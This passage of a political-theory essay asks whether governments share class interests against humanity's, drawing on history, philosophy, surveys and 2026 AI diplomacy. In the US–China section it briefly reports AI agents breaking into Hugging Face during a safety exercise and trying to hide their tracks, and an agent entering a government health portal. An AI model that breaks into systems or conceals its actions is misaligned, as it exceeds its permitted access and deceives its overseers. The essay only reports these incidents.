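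Rousseau's other reason is close to the modern idea of a positional interest. He thought kings wanted only to extend their rule abroad and make it more absolute at home. Peace would make all of them richer, but a king who wants more power than his neighbours isn't interested in gains they share. According to the translation in *The European Union*, Rousseau expected princes to oppose the league's creation with all their strength, even though they would defend it just as hard if it existed.

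For a while after the French Revolution and Napoleon, European rulers feared revolt more than they feared their neighbours, and some helped each other suppress it. In 1815 the monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia signed the Holy Alliance, promising to help one another as Christian brothers. When revolts broke out in Spain and Naples in 1820, their governments met at Troppau, in what is now the Czech Republic. They declared that any state whose government changed through revolution in a way that threatened other states would cease to belong to the European alliance, and that they would bring it back, by force if necessary. In March 1821 an Austrian army restored the king of Naples to absolute power.

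The Troppau Protocol is one of the clearest historical cases of rulers acting together to protect their shared interests as a class. Although they had rival claims to territory and influence, they cooperated against people who wanted to limit royal power. But the protocol protected kings rather than governments as such. It treated a new constitutional government as illegitimate, however firmly it held office. Britain, where ministers answered to a parliament, refused to join.

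The solidarity also did not last. In 1828 Russia went to war with the Ottoman sultan, whose Greek subjects had rebelled. In 1849 Russian troops helped Austria crush a revolution in Hungary, but by 1855 Austria was threatening to join Russia's enemies in the Crimean War.

Rivalry protected exiles then too. Lajos Kossuth, who had led the Hungarian revolution, fled to the Ottoman Empire. Austria and Russia demanded that the sultan surrender the refugees, but he refused, with British and French warships nearby to support him. The Austrian chancellor Klemens von Metternich, who had done more than anyone to bring about the Troppau Protocol, had already fled to London in 1848.

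The scholar Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society when they recognise some common interests and accept common rules. The first goal of this society is to preserve the society of states, so that states remain the main political actors and no empire, church or company replaces them. The second is to maintain its members' independence. Bull ranked peace below both, because states have often gone to war to protect one or the other.

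Bull thought that governments gain this recognition by sacrificing other people's rights. By accepting one another's sovereignty, he wrote, they enter a "conspiracy of silence" about the rights and duties of their respective citizens. He added that governments soften this conspiracy when they give asylum to political refugees, the practice that North and South would agree to end.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a fairly pure modern case of this silence. Five governments founded it in 1967, with non-interference as its main principle. Ginsburg notes that there was no regional criticism of the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, or of Indonesia's occupation of East Timor. The principle also barred members from openly supporting rebels in neighbouring countries. Many members were new states with colonial borders and several ethnic groups, and their people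 had plenty to gain from this rule because a neighbour who armed a rebellion could have started a long civil war.

*Bull's Political Vision* (Humphreys, 2017) explains that Bull distinguished order among states from order "among mankind as a whole" and valued the first largely because it supports the second. Bull called his book an implicit defence of the states system, and he saw the society of states as only one element of that system, alongside war and the struggle for power. His work offers a mechanism by which governments could share an interest, since they can recognise one another to their citizens' detriment, but he didn't conclude that people would be better off if governments cooperated less.

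### Elected and unelected governments

The kings at Troppau and the presidents of the SCO all feared losing power to their own people in ways that an elected prime minister doesn't. Critics of premise 2 can therefore argue that differences between types of regime outweigh the interests governments share by holding office, and that the exile treaties are evidence only about autocrats.

Ginsburg supports this objection with a theory that assumes all leaders want to stay in office. An elected leader who loses can stand again if elections continue, so she has reason to support institutions that will also bind her successors. A dictator who loses power may also lose his freedom or his life, so he will want foreign help with repression and avoid anything that could strengthen his opponents, such as an international court that hears cases in public. Ginsburg distinguishes between international law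 that promotes democracy, law that is neutral between regimes, and "authoritarian international law", which helps autocrats keep or extend their power. He expects more of the last kind as autocracies gain influence.

If North became a democracy in the exile game, its critics would stay at home because nobody would jail them, and South would have no exiles to host. North would still gain 2 by hosting South's critics, and South would still lose 3. Under a treaty, North would now lose 2 and gain nothing. South could offer it something worth between 2 and 3, perhaps a cheap gas contract, and North's ministers might accept. But if returning the exiles also made the ministers lose 2 through lost votes and court defeats, they would want more than 4. South would never offer more than 3, so the two governments could not make a deal.

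Kuwait, a monarchy with an elected parliament, is a partial example. Its legislature delayed the Gulf security agreement because members and civil society groups feared that it would undermine the constitution. Cooley writes that after Kuwait ratified the agreement, the authorities reportedly detained three prominent activists at Saudi Arabia's request.

Election observers give another reason to take the objection seriously. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members include most Western democracies, has long sent observers who publicly report when a foreign president has cheated. Elected governments would hardly pay for this if they mainly wanted to protect office-holders from outside scrutiny. The Commonwealth of Independent States set up its own observers. Cooley, writing in 2015, found that the two groups of observers had reached opposite verdicts on every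 election in the region that both observed, except Ukraine's in 2010.

Treaty statistics are harder to interpret. In a set of about 9,000 bilateral treaties from 1949 to 2017, Ginsburg found that an authoritarian government was more than ten times as likely to conclude a treaty with a democracy as with another authoritarian government. This suggests that the two kinds of government did not form hostile camps. But the data cover only treaties that governments deposited with the UN, and China deposited none until 1985. Agreements between secret police forces are probably the least likely to be deposited.

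Hurd (2020), in *Legal Games*, doubts that anyone can measure the contrast between democracies and autocracies. Researchers who sort countries into these groups have to reduce complicated facts to a single number, and they disagree about what the number means. He thinks Ginsburg's article shows, perhaps inadvertently, how alike governments are, since all of them use international law to get what they want. Australia used its reading of a whaling treaty to try to stop Japan's whalers, just as Russia used legal claims about Crimea to pursue its own interests.

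Hurd is probably right about the measurements, but his main point does little to support premise 2, because two litigants who both use the law selfishly may want opposite results, as Australia and Japan did.

Better support comes from cases in which elected governments wanted the same thing as unelected ones. Mallat, in *Limits of Authoritarian International Law*, objects that the SCO's "three evils" are too close to ideas in liberal international law to distinguish authoritarian law from it. Cooley himself says the turn to counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was the most powerful source of the norms that now compete with liberal democracy. Democracies played a large part in that turn. The Security Council had created a terrorist sanctions list in 1999, and in 2001 it authorised governments to draw up their own, without clear criteria for adding names or any procedure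 for removing them.

Cooley says governments then began trading favours by accepting one another's lists. A government that wants its separatists on everyone's list has good reason not to question the names on another government's. Red notices, in which the police organisation Interpol asks states to find and arrest a wanted person, rose from 1,277 in 2002 to 8,132 in 2012. Some of that increase must reflect ordinary crime and better record-keeping, but the watchdog Fair Trials attributed a large part of it to governments such as Russia's, Iran's and Venezuela's.

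The objection weakens some of the four interests more than others. It barely weakens the interest in military freedom, because elected governments with powerful armies dislike outside limits at least as much as autocrats do. Its effect on the interest in surveillance is also limited. Elected governments accept oversight from judges and data protection offices that an autocrat would not, but after 2001 they still expanded their surveillance powers, often with public support.

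Sovereignty is a weaker shared interest, because democratic governments have founded courts and monitoring bodies that criticise other governments and sometimes the founders themselves. But elected governments don't always criticise others. Cooley thinks Brazil and South Africa held back from criticising their neighbours' elections because they wanted to be accepted as regional leaders. A government can have this motive for protecting other office-holders even if it doesn't fear its own voters.

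Differences in regime type weaken governments' shared interest in controlling information more than any other shared interest. An autocrat has to manage what people know about him to survive. An elected minister would often like to do the same, but she may be in opposition after the next election and will then need newspapers that the government can't close. Her voters also expect to read what they like. But the division between autocracies and democracies isn't complete. By 2015, India, Mexico and Canada had all made it harder for foreign-funded campaign groups to operate, which suggests that elected governments can also lose patience with critics funded from abroad.

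## Where governments' interests part from humanity's

Many of the interests governments share are harmless. They all want fewer epidemics, and even Olson's bandit wants his subjects to prosper up to a point. Premise 3 is that some shared interests conflict with humanity's. Whether that's true depends partly on what counts as humanity's interests, and philosophers have at least three serious answers.

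### Three accounts of humanity's interests

One account of humanity's interests is the sum of everybody's well-being, with each person counted equally. Another sets a minimum of basic rights that nobody may violate, however much others would gain. A third is based on what people would accept if they knew the facts and were free to refuse.

Suppose police could use the tool that identifies anonymous writers either freely or only with a judge's order. Because judges take time, free use prevents 40 more serious assaults a year. It also sends 15 critics to prison and makes 100,000 people stop criticising the government online. If an assault reduces its victim's well-being by 50 units and prison reduces a critic's by 60, free use gains 2,000 units and loses 900, before counting the people who fell silent. If silence reduces each of those people's well-being by 0.01 units, free use has a net gain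 of 100, but at 0.02 units it has a net loss of 900. Nobody can measure a difference that small, and a minister who wants the tool will probably believe the lower figure.

On the basic-rights account, jailing the 15 prisoners for their opinions is wrong even though it prevents assaults. But the people who would have been assaulted also have a right to safety, so the government still has to do something to protect them.

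The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known version of the third account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The word "reasonably" matters because without it, every person on Earth would have a veto. Scanlon compares people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. The critic has a strong complaint against free use, and the assault victim has one against slow judges. Both could probably accept a judge who answers within the hour.

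| Account | When a power that governments want conflicts with humanity's interests |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | People lose more from it, all together, than they gain |
| Basic rights | It lets officials do something to a person that nobody may do |
| Informed acceptance | It lasts only because people don't know about it or can't refuse it |

A secret programme that prevented attacks could pass the welfare test but fail the acceptance test. The US government's bulk collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, probably failed both. An official oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

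Total welfare is the easiest of these standards for governments to meet, but even its defenders expect some conflict between governments' interests and humanity's. Posner (2006), in *International Law*, judges international law by the well-being of everyone in the world. He thinks citizens can't easily monitor or punish governments that act against them, so governments will sometimes reject international law that would benefit their own citizens.

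Posner also describes a conflict that premise 3 shouldn't count. States have an incentive to push burdens onto people outside their borders, and their own citizens may fully support this. If a country's voters are happy to pollute a river that flows into the next country, one people is harming another, and the government has no separate interest. A fair test of premise 3 has to look for powers that help office-holders but harm people in general, including their own citizens.

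### Peoples and trustees

John Rawls thought that states, as traditionally understood, were the wrong parties to a fair agreement. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagines representatives of peoples, rather than states, who choose principles for international relations without knowing how large, rich or strong their own countries are. States had traditionally claimed the power to go to war in pursuit of their policies and to treat their own populations more or less as they liked, and Rawls objected to both. He also thought such states care mainly about their power over other states. A people has interests too, such as its territory, safety and free institutions, but it will limit them to be fair to other peoples, and it wants to be their equal.

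Rawls comes close to making premise 3 true by definition, since he describes a people by leaving out whatever he distrusts in a state. His description shows which interests he thought had no place in a just world, but it isn't evidence about how governments behave. Those interests roughly include two of the four that supporters of the argument usually name, military advantage and freedom from outside scrutiny.

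Surveillance is harder to rule out under Rawls's standard. He accepts "decent" peoples as well as liberal ones. They may lack elections, but they are peaceful, consult their members and respect a short list of human rights. These include life, freedom from slavery, personal property, some freedom of conscience and equal treatment under the law, but not full freedom of speech. A decent government must listen to dissent and reply to it, so the anonymous critic could demand an answer, but nothing on the list clearly stops the police from identifying her. The UN's 1966 covenant on civil and political rights has a longer list that includes privacy and expression, and the officer's request looks much harder to justify under it. People who agree that governments must respect some basic rights can therefore still disagree about this case.

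In practice, government officials represent a people in international negotiations. The philosopher Allen Buchanan objected in 2000 that Rawls also treats each people as politically united, although many countries contain minorities who want protection from the majority that speaks for them.

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti would keep the system of sovereign states but require each state to take foreigners' interests into account. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he says that lawyers used to think of a sovereign as the owner of a secluded mansion, but that a sovereign today is more like the owner of a small flat in a crowded building, where what one household does affects the others. He adds that each state has exclusive control of part of the world's resources, and that foreigners matter as much morally as its citizens do. He concludes that a government planning a dam should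 hear the people who live downstream in the next country, weigh their interests and explain its decision. It may still put its own citizens first, but it shouldn't harm foreigners when it could avoid doing so without giving anything up.

Premise 3 would be much weaker if governments behaved as Benvenisti says they ought to, but trust law exists because trustees are sometimes tempted to serve themselves. A farmer below a foreign dam usually has no court in which to sue, as the beneficiary of a family trust would. The idea of governments as trustees also has a poor history. After the First World War, the League of Nations described the government of former German and Ottoman territories as a "sacred trust of civilisation", and the trustees ran many of them much like colonies.

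### Surveillance that prevents a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best argument that people may need more surveillance than they would like in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make one at home from simple materials. Out of billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and civilisation would probably not survive them.

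He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any action will appeal to somebody. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

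One remedy Bostrom considers is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems look for signs of forbidden work, and human officers check what the systems flag. He doesn't recommend building it and warns that such powers could lead to tyranny. But he also thinks it would be dangerous to be unable to build it in time if an invention like the home-made bomb appeared.

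The answer on the welfare account depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose devastation would kill 15 per cent of 8 billion people, or 1.2 billion. If the tags cut the chance of that happening this century from 2 per cent to 1, they save 12 million lives on average. Suppose they also add 1 percentage point to the chance of a lasting world tyranny, which would take away a tenth of what makes each of 8 billion lives worth living. The average loss is then equivalent to 8 million lives, so the tags are worth having. They stop being worth having if they add 2 points, because the loss rises to the equivalent of 16 million lives.

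The basic-rights account gives some support to the tags. The right to life is on every list of basic rights, and a government that let someone destroy a city to protect privacy would hardly be respecting that right. Informed people might also accept a lot of monitoring if they believed the danger was real and the system looked only for bombs and germs.

So surveillance can serve people as well as governments, but the argument for using it to prevent catastrophes doesn't extend to other uses. A system that detects home laboratories needn't also identify the interior minister's critics, who threaten only the minister. The interests of governments and humanity conflict over what else a government might do with the tags.

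Bostrom's paper gives another reason to be suspicious of governments. He worries about what states might do as well as individuals, for example if a technology rewarded whichever great power attacked first. Watching citizens would not prevent such an attack. That would take an institution strong enough to restrain governments, which Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world might need as much as it needs to police citizens. Governments have an obvious reason to adopt the policing without accepting limits on themselves.

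### Public approval of facial recognition

Many people approve of surveillance that privacy campaigners oppose. For *Between security and convenience* (2021), Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed about 6,600 internet users in four countries in 2019. They found that 67 per cent in China accepted facial recognition technology in general, as did 50 per cent in the United Kingdom, 48 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Germany. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 10,000 American adults on widespread police use of the technology. Forty-six per cent thought it would be good for society, 27 per cent thought it would be bad and the rest weren't sure.

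These surveys are several years old, so opinions may have changed, and the answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed 4,109 adults in 2019 for *Beyond Face Value*. Seventy per cent would let police use facial recognition in criminal investigations, but 55 per cent wanted the government to restrict police use, and 46 per cent wanted to be able to opt out. Among people from ethnic minorities, 56 per cent wanted an opt-out. So some of the people who approve of police use also want a restriction like the judge's order in the invented case.

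The Chinese figure may be too high, because people may not tell a stranger that they dislike something their government does. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tested this in 2019 with a list experiment. Each person in one group sees, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one about supporting the government. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent of people must agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed an answer. Measured this way, support for the regime in China was about 25 percentage points lower than in answers to direct questions. If the same gap applied to facial recognition, which it may not, Chinese acceptance would be about 42 per cent, below the British figure.

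Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao came closer to measuring what informed people would accept. In an experiment published in 2022, they measured 750 Chinese students' support for the government's social credit system, which rates people and firms on their conduct. Support fell significantly among students who were told how the government could use the system for repression. It didn't rise among those told that the system kept order, perhaps because they had already heard this from the state media.

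Public approval therefore seriously weakens a version of premise 3 in which people and governments simply want opposite things. Most people seem content for police to use cameras to search for a suspect's face. It's less clear that they approve of everything governments would do with the same cameras, and approval shrank in the one experiment that told participants about political uses.

### Sovereignty and weak countries

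Sovereignty may be the main thing that keeps foreign soldiers out of a small country with a large neighbour, though supporters of the argument tend to treat it as protection for bad governments. The rule against invasion didn't stop Russia from attacking Ukraine in 2022, but it gave other governments a reason to send help, and 141 of them voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the attack.

Borders also let people who disagree live under different laws. Posner argues that the number of states reflects a trade-off, since large populations can share the cost of public goods, but people whose tastes and values differ too much can't govern themselves together. Someone who cares only about total welfare therefore has a reason to respect borders, even though borders are morally arbitrary.

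Cambodia is the hardest case for this defence. The Khmer Rouge government killed well over a million of its own people in less than four years. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 and drove it from power, for reasons that had little to do with human rights. Most governments condemned the invasion. The rule that protects weak peoples from strong states helped the Khmer Rouge, later in coalition with other groups, keep Cambodia's seat at the UN through the 1980s.

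Philosophers who disagree about the value of sovereignty agree more than one might expect about such cases. In Posner's summary, Michael Walzer, who gives political communities considerable moral weight, would allow intervention against massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. David Luban would allow it to protect "socially basic" human rights more generally. Peter Singer gives national sovereignty no moral weight, but he expects that states left to decide for themselves when to intervene would use humanitarian reasons as a pretext for aggression. He would therefore leave the decision to a reformed UN with elected delegates allotted by population, and a single delegate for any authoritarian state that refused to hold elections.

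Humanity has an interest in a fairly strong rule against foreign interference, with exceptions for atrocities. Governments want the rule too, and those that mistreat their people want it without the exceptions. Because these interests overlap so much, wording such as "national law" is hard to judge. If a small country's police, courts and hospitals all ran on AI systems from abroad, a rule that the systems must follow local law would protect its people from meddling by a foreign government. The same rule would also let the local police use those systems to find people who criticize the government.

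### The UN consultation of 2026

Before the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the organisers asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners what it should discuss, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building (help with computing power, skills, data and institutions), according to an announcement that IT-Online, a South African technology site, published when the session opened. Most other groups put safety first. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* has nearly the same text, which appears to be the UN's own.

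At first sight, this is what premise 3 predicts. Governments want more capacity, which might include surveillance, while everyone else wants to be safe.

The method makes the result much weaker, because respondents didn't rank the themes. They could choose up to four of the seven listed on the form, which is reproduced in Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). "First" presumably means the theme that most respondents in a group ticked. If 80 of 100 governments ticked capacity-building and 78 ticked safety, capacity-building would come first even though almost as many chose safety. A respondent who ticked four themes at random would have a 57 per cent chance of picking any given one. The announcement gives neither percentages nor the number of governments that answered.

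The respondents were also self-selected, and the campaign groups among them don't represent humanity any more than governments do. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that civil society sent the largest share of the submissions and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

Poverty is a simpler explanation than an interest that governments share as a class. Most UN member states are developing countries, so a poll of governments is largely a poll of poorer countries, while companies and technical experts come disproportionately from rich ones. A country with few data centres and engineers will ask for help getting more, whoever is in office. IT-Online quotes the head of the UN's telecommunications agency as saying that 2.2 billion people are still offline, and most of them would presumably like their governments to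 get this help.

Campaigners from the same countries asked for similar things. Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for the Dialogue to prioritise financing, capacity-building and more accountability for large technology companies. The alliance's written submission suggests building on a proposed global fund for AI and tracking the money. Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), another campaign group, wanted the Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" towards harms that people already suffer, especially in the global South. These groups don't govern anyone, so an interest shared by governments can't explain their requests.

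The overall result can't show whether governments chose capacity-building because they govern or because their countries are poor. If they chose it because they govern, rich governments should have chosen it about as often as poor ones, and more often than civil society groups in their own countries did. If they chose it because their countries are poor, rich governments should have favoured safety, like most other respondents. The UN could easily check this by sorting the answers by country and type of respondent.

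The discussions gave much weight to capacity, according to the co-chairs' report on the session. Two of the four areas of convergence in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* concern it. One is the importance of capacity and not just access, and the other is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Nothing in the summary suggests that the help would consist mainly of surveillance equipment, which would be a worry, but a government with better computers and engineers can also use them to watch people.

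### The US–China talks

Keeping AI systems under control is the clearest case in which rival governments and people want the same thing. An AI system that its developers couldn't stop might attack a ministry or a hospital in any country, including the one that built it. Smaller incidents have already happened. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, cites reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health data.

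Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House gave much the same account, though the White House called the technology "super intelligence".

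Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments haven't said which incidents the channel is for. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

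Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would also share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this promise isn't in any written statement from the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

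The dialogue was to resume on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). Neither government seems to have published any results. A few days earlier, Abiri (2026) had proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

People have good reason to welcome all this on any of the three accounts. A warning that stops a cyberattack on a hospital saves lives, violates nobody's rights and would be easy to explain to a patient. If all of governments' shared interests were like this one, premise 3 would be false.

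Some of the agenda is more ambiguous. Bessent has said the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Almost everyone wants to keep such weapons from terrorists, but in May he had spoken more broadly of making sure that non-state actors don't get hold of "these models". Universities, newspapers and opposition parties are also non-state actors. A rule against helping anyone make a virus serves people and governments alike, but a rule that only governments may have the best models would leave a government's critics with much weaker tools than the police looking for them.

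"Human control" has the same ambiguity. Xi told Trump that they should ensure AI stays under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. A system that obeys a general or the interior minister is under human control. People and governments both lose if nobody controls the system, but they may want different humans to control it.

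## How bargaining among governments keeps what they share

Premise 4 is that joint bodies of governments keep the interests their members share and drop the ones that divide them. This could happen unintentionally, because a negotiation combines many positions. It could also happen on purpose, if office-holders notice that they can help one another against their opponents at home.

### An average of 193 governments

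Suppose a single number describes how freely police may use an AI system to identify anonymous writers. Zero is the rule that would be best for humanity, and higher numbers give the police more freedom. Each government's position is then a sum:

position = humanity's ideal + shared bias + the government's own deviation

The shared bias is what every government wants because it governs. The deviation comes from everything else that shapes a government's position, such as its voters, its ideology and its particular enemies. Suppose the bias is 2 points toward looser limits on the police, and the deviations average zero with a standard deviation of 5, so that about two-thirds of governments lie within 5 points of their average. About a third of governments would then want stricter limits than humanity's ideal, and someone looking at governments one at a time would hardly notice the bias.

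If the governments' individual deviations are independent, averaging their positions shrinks those deviations but leaves the shared bias of 2. The standard deviation of the average is 5 divided by the square root of the number of governments. For 193 governments that is about 0.36, so their average position is about 2, give or take 0.36. Adding another hundred governments would reduce the 0.36 but not the 2, because each would have the same bias. Giving half the votes to people who don't govern, and who lack the bias, would reduce the 2 to 1.

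This is the simplest case for premise 4, but it also shows an advantage of bodies of governments. The typical distance between one government and humanity's ideal is the square root of 2² + 5², or about 5.4, while the average of all governments is only about 2 from that ideal. Fewer than three governments in ten are closer to the ideal than the average is. So if the alternative to a joint rule is a rule from one government, perhaps the one whose companies build the best models, people would usually do better with the joint rule.

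Governments also follow allies and vote in blocs, so their deviations aren't really independent. If the 193 behaved like ten equal blocs whose members always agreed, the average would be 2, give or take 1.6, and luck would matter nearly as much as the bias. The bias might change too. In *Delegation Under Contestation*, Nanou (2026) asks whether governments agree before they give an international body authority or come to agree because its authority grows. If authority produces agreement, diplomats who meet every year could come to share more than they did at first.

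Majority voting gives roughly the same result as averaging, because on a single scale the winning text tends to be the one preferred by the government in the middle, which is also at about 2. Consensus can give a very different result, because any government can veto a text. Suppose there is no agreement yet and the police do much as they like, which is 10 on the scale. About 5 per cent of governments, or 11 of the 193, want a number above 10. Each would veto any text that lowered the number, so it would stay at 10, five times as far from humanity's ideal as the shared bias alone would put it.

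In that example, the harm under consensus comes mostly from disagreement among governments. A dozen governments that want a great deal of police freedom stop the other 180 from limiting it. A phrase such as "national law" is then attractive because it lets all of them agree on a text while leaving the police at 10. Premise 4, taken literally, fits majority voting better than consensus, though its supporters usually have consensus in mind.

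### Collusion among office-holders

In 1986 the economist Roland Vaubel gave the best-known account of deliberate collusion among governments. Economists had mostly explained international agreements by the reasons negotiators gave to the press and the aims stated in organisations' charters. Vaubel instead used public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials look after their own interests, as shopkeepers do. Governments compete a little, because firms and savers can leave a country that taxes them too heavily, and voters can see whether people in neighbouring countries are doing better. If all governments agree to do the same thing, nobody gains by leaving and voters have nothing to compare. Vaubel saw a systematic tendency for governments to collude at the expense of citizens, even when no politician is unusually bad.

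In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff worked out how well-meaning central banks can do worse by cooperating, because cooperation removes the restraint of competition. When a central bank prints money to create jobs, its currency falls, which makes imports more expensive and discourages it from printing more. If all central banks print money together, no currency falls against the others and that discouragement disappears. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation ends up higher and there are no extra jobs.

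Vaubel supported some international cooperation. He wanted governments to agree to remove barriers to trade and the movement of capital, and he worried that collusion would discredit such agreements. It can be hard to tell collusion from the cooperation he wanted. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies. This could be seen as a cartel of tax collectors, or as governments stopping companies from playing them off against one another, as many of their voters wanted. Surveillance is easier to classify, at least for the anonymous writer. If the police in her country can identify her but the police in a neighbouring country can't, she can move there and keep writing, which a common surveillance rule would prevent.

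Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, focuses more on how cooperation changes politics at home. Earlier negotiation theorists had pointed out that a minister gains bargaining power abroad if she can truthfully say her parliament will never accept a proposal, so she might welcome a strict parliament. Moravcsik thinks leaders usually care more about domestic politics and would rather have a parliament that constrains them less. They can loosen those constraints by forming an "executive cartel", in which governments help one another gain power over their domestic opponents. He lists four resources that shift towards ministers when a policy moves from parliament to an international meeting.

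| Resource | How ministers gain | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Only they can propose or block a text | The opposition can't table a judge's order |
| Institutions | Parliament votes yes or no on a finished text, or doesn't vote | Members can't amend "national law" |
| Information | They know what other governments would have accepted | The minister can say that nothing better was on offer |
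| Ideas | They can present the policy as a promise to allies | Critics of the tool appear to oppose cooperation |

A minister can get more of what she wants from parliament when it must accept or reject her proposal without amending it. Suppose police access to an AI tool is measured on a scale where 0 is the current law, which allows none. Parliament would like 4 and the minister would like 10. If she proposes an ordinary bill, members amend it to 4. If she returns from abroad with a treaty they cannot amend, they will accept a level just below 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is. If rejecting the treaty would also embarrass the country, and members count that as a loss of 1, she can get almost 9.

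But the trick works only if parliament is dissatisfied with the existing law. If the law already stood at 4, members would reject any treaty that moved it, or at most accept a move to just under 5 to avoid the embarrassment. Ministers therefore have most to gain on new subjects where parliament wants a rule but hasn't yet passed one, and AI raises many such subjects.

Moravcsik tested his theory on the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, because many scholars thought it was weakening national governments. In 1974 its heads of government set up the European Council, where they met several times a year, each with a single assistant. Edward Heath, a former British prime minister, recalled that the Council's main purpose was to let leaders propose compromises that their own ministers, officials or interest groups might otherwise have blocked. Majority voting also helped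 leaders at home, even though it meant a government could lose a vote in Brussels, because a lobby could no longer stop a measure just by persuading its own government to veto it.

His four main cases all come from a community whose laws national courts enforce. A UN resolution has no such force, so a minister has a weaker argument that parliament must comply with it. The leaders in these cases also used their new freedom largely against narrow interests, such as industries that wanted protection from foreign competitors. An executive cartel can serve the public when it defeats opponents who were serving only themselves.

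### Wolf's "new raison d'état"

*Raison d'état*, or reason of state, is the old doctrine that rulers may do what is necessary to preserve the state and their control of it. The German political scientist Klaus Dieter Wolf thinks that governments now pursue the same aim through international agreements, as the title of Wolf (1999), *The New Raison d'État as a Problem for Democracy in World Society*, suggests. Weller (1999), *Demokratie in der Globalisierungsfalle*, quotes his central claim that states used to help one another stay independent of their own societies by threatening each other with war, and that governments now do so by agreeing to limit one another's freedom to act.

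The theory predicts, as Moravcsik does, that a government may accept limits on what it can do abroad even when it gets nothing from other governments in return, because the limits free it from people at home. Wolf thinks governments started to do this more because citizens were demanding a greater say and because companies and campaign groups were operating across borders. He uses the theory to explain why the public so often loses control of decisions that move to an international body, which would be puzzling if ministers were only honest problem-solvers. He doesn't claim that the theory explains all cooperation.

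Weller himself offers a more ordinary explanation for part of that puzzle. Negotiators need a broad mandate so that they can trade concessions, and they compromise more easily in private because in public they have to defend their positions. We should therefore expect private negotiations whether ministers want to escape parliament or just want an agreement. Weller also mentions an objection from the political scientist Jürgen Neyer, who studied the committees that work out the details of European rules. Neyer found that governments accepted more limits on their own autonomy there than we would expect from Wolf's theory.

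Koenig-Archibugi (2004), in *International governance as new raison d'etat?*, tested the theory across countries. If governments hand powers to joint bodies to get round opponents at home, those with the most to gain at home should most want strong joint bodies. He compared how much "institutional depth" European governments wanted in the EU's common foreign and security policy (roughly, how far they would let common institutions decide). Foreign policy is a hard test because ministers already have more freedom there than in most domestic matters. He nevertheless concluded that what he calls "collusive delegation" can be a significant factor in the creation of international bodies.

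That result is cautious, and his other study of the subject gives more reason for caution. *Explaining government preferences for institutional change in EU foreign and security policy* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2004) compared the fifteen governments that were then EU members and tested several explanations for their preferences. A country's power and its people's sense of a European identity both mattered. National ideas about sovereignty, as expressed in the country's constitution, also mattered to a remarkable degree. A federal country such as Germany already divides power between levels of government and may find it natural to add another. But a federal government also faces more opponents at home, in its regions and often in an upper house, so it has more reason to seek a way around them. Fifteen cases are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence.

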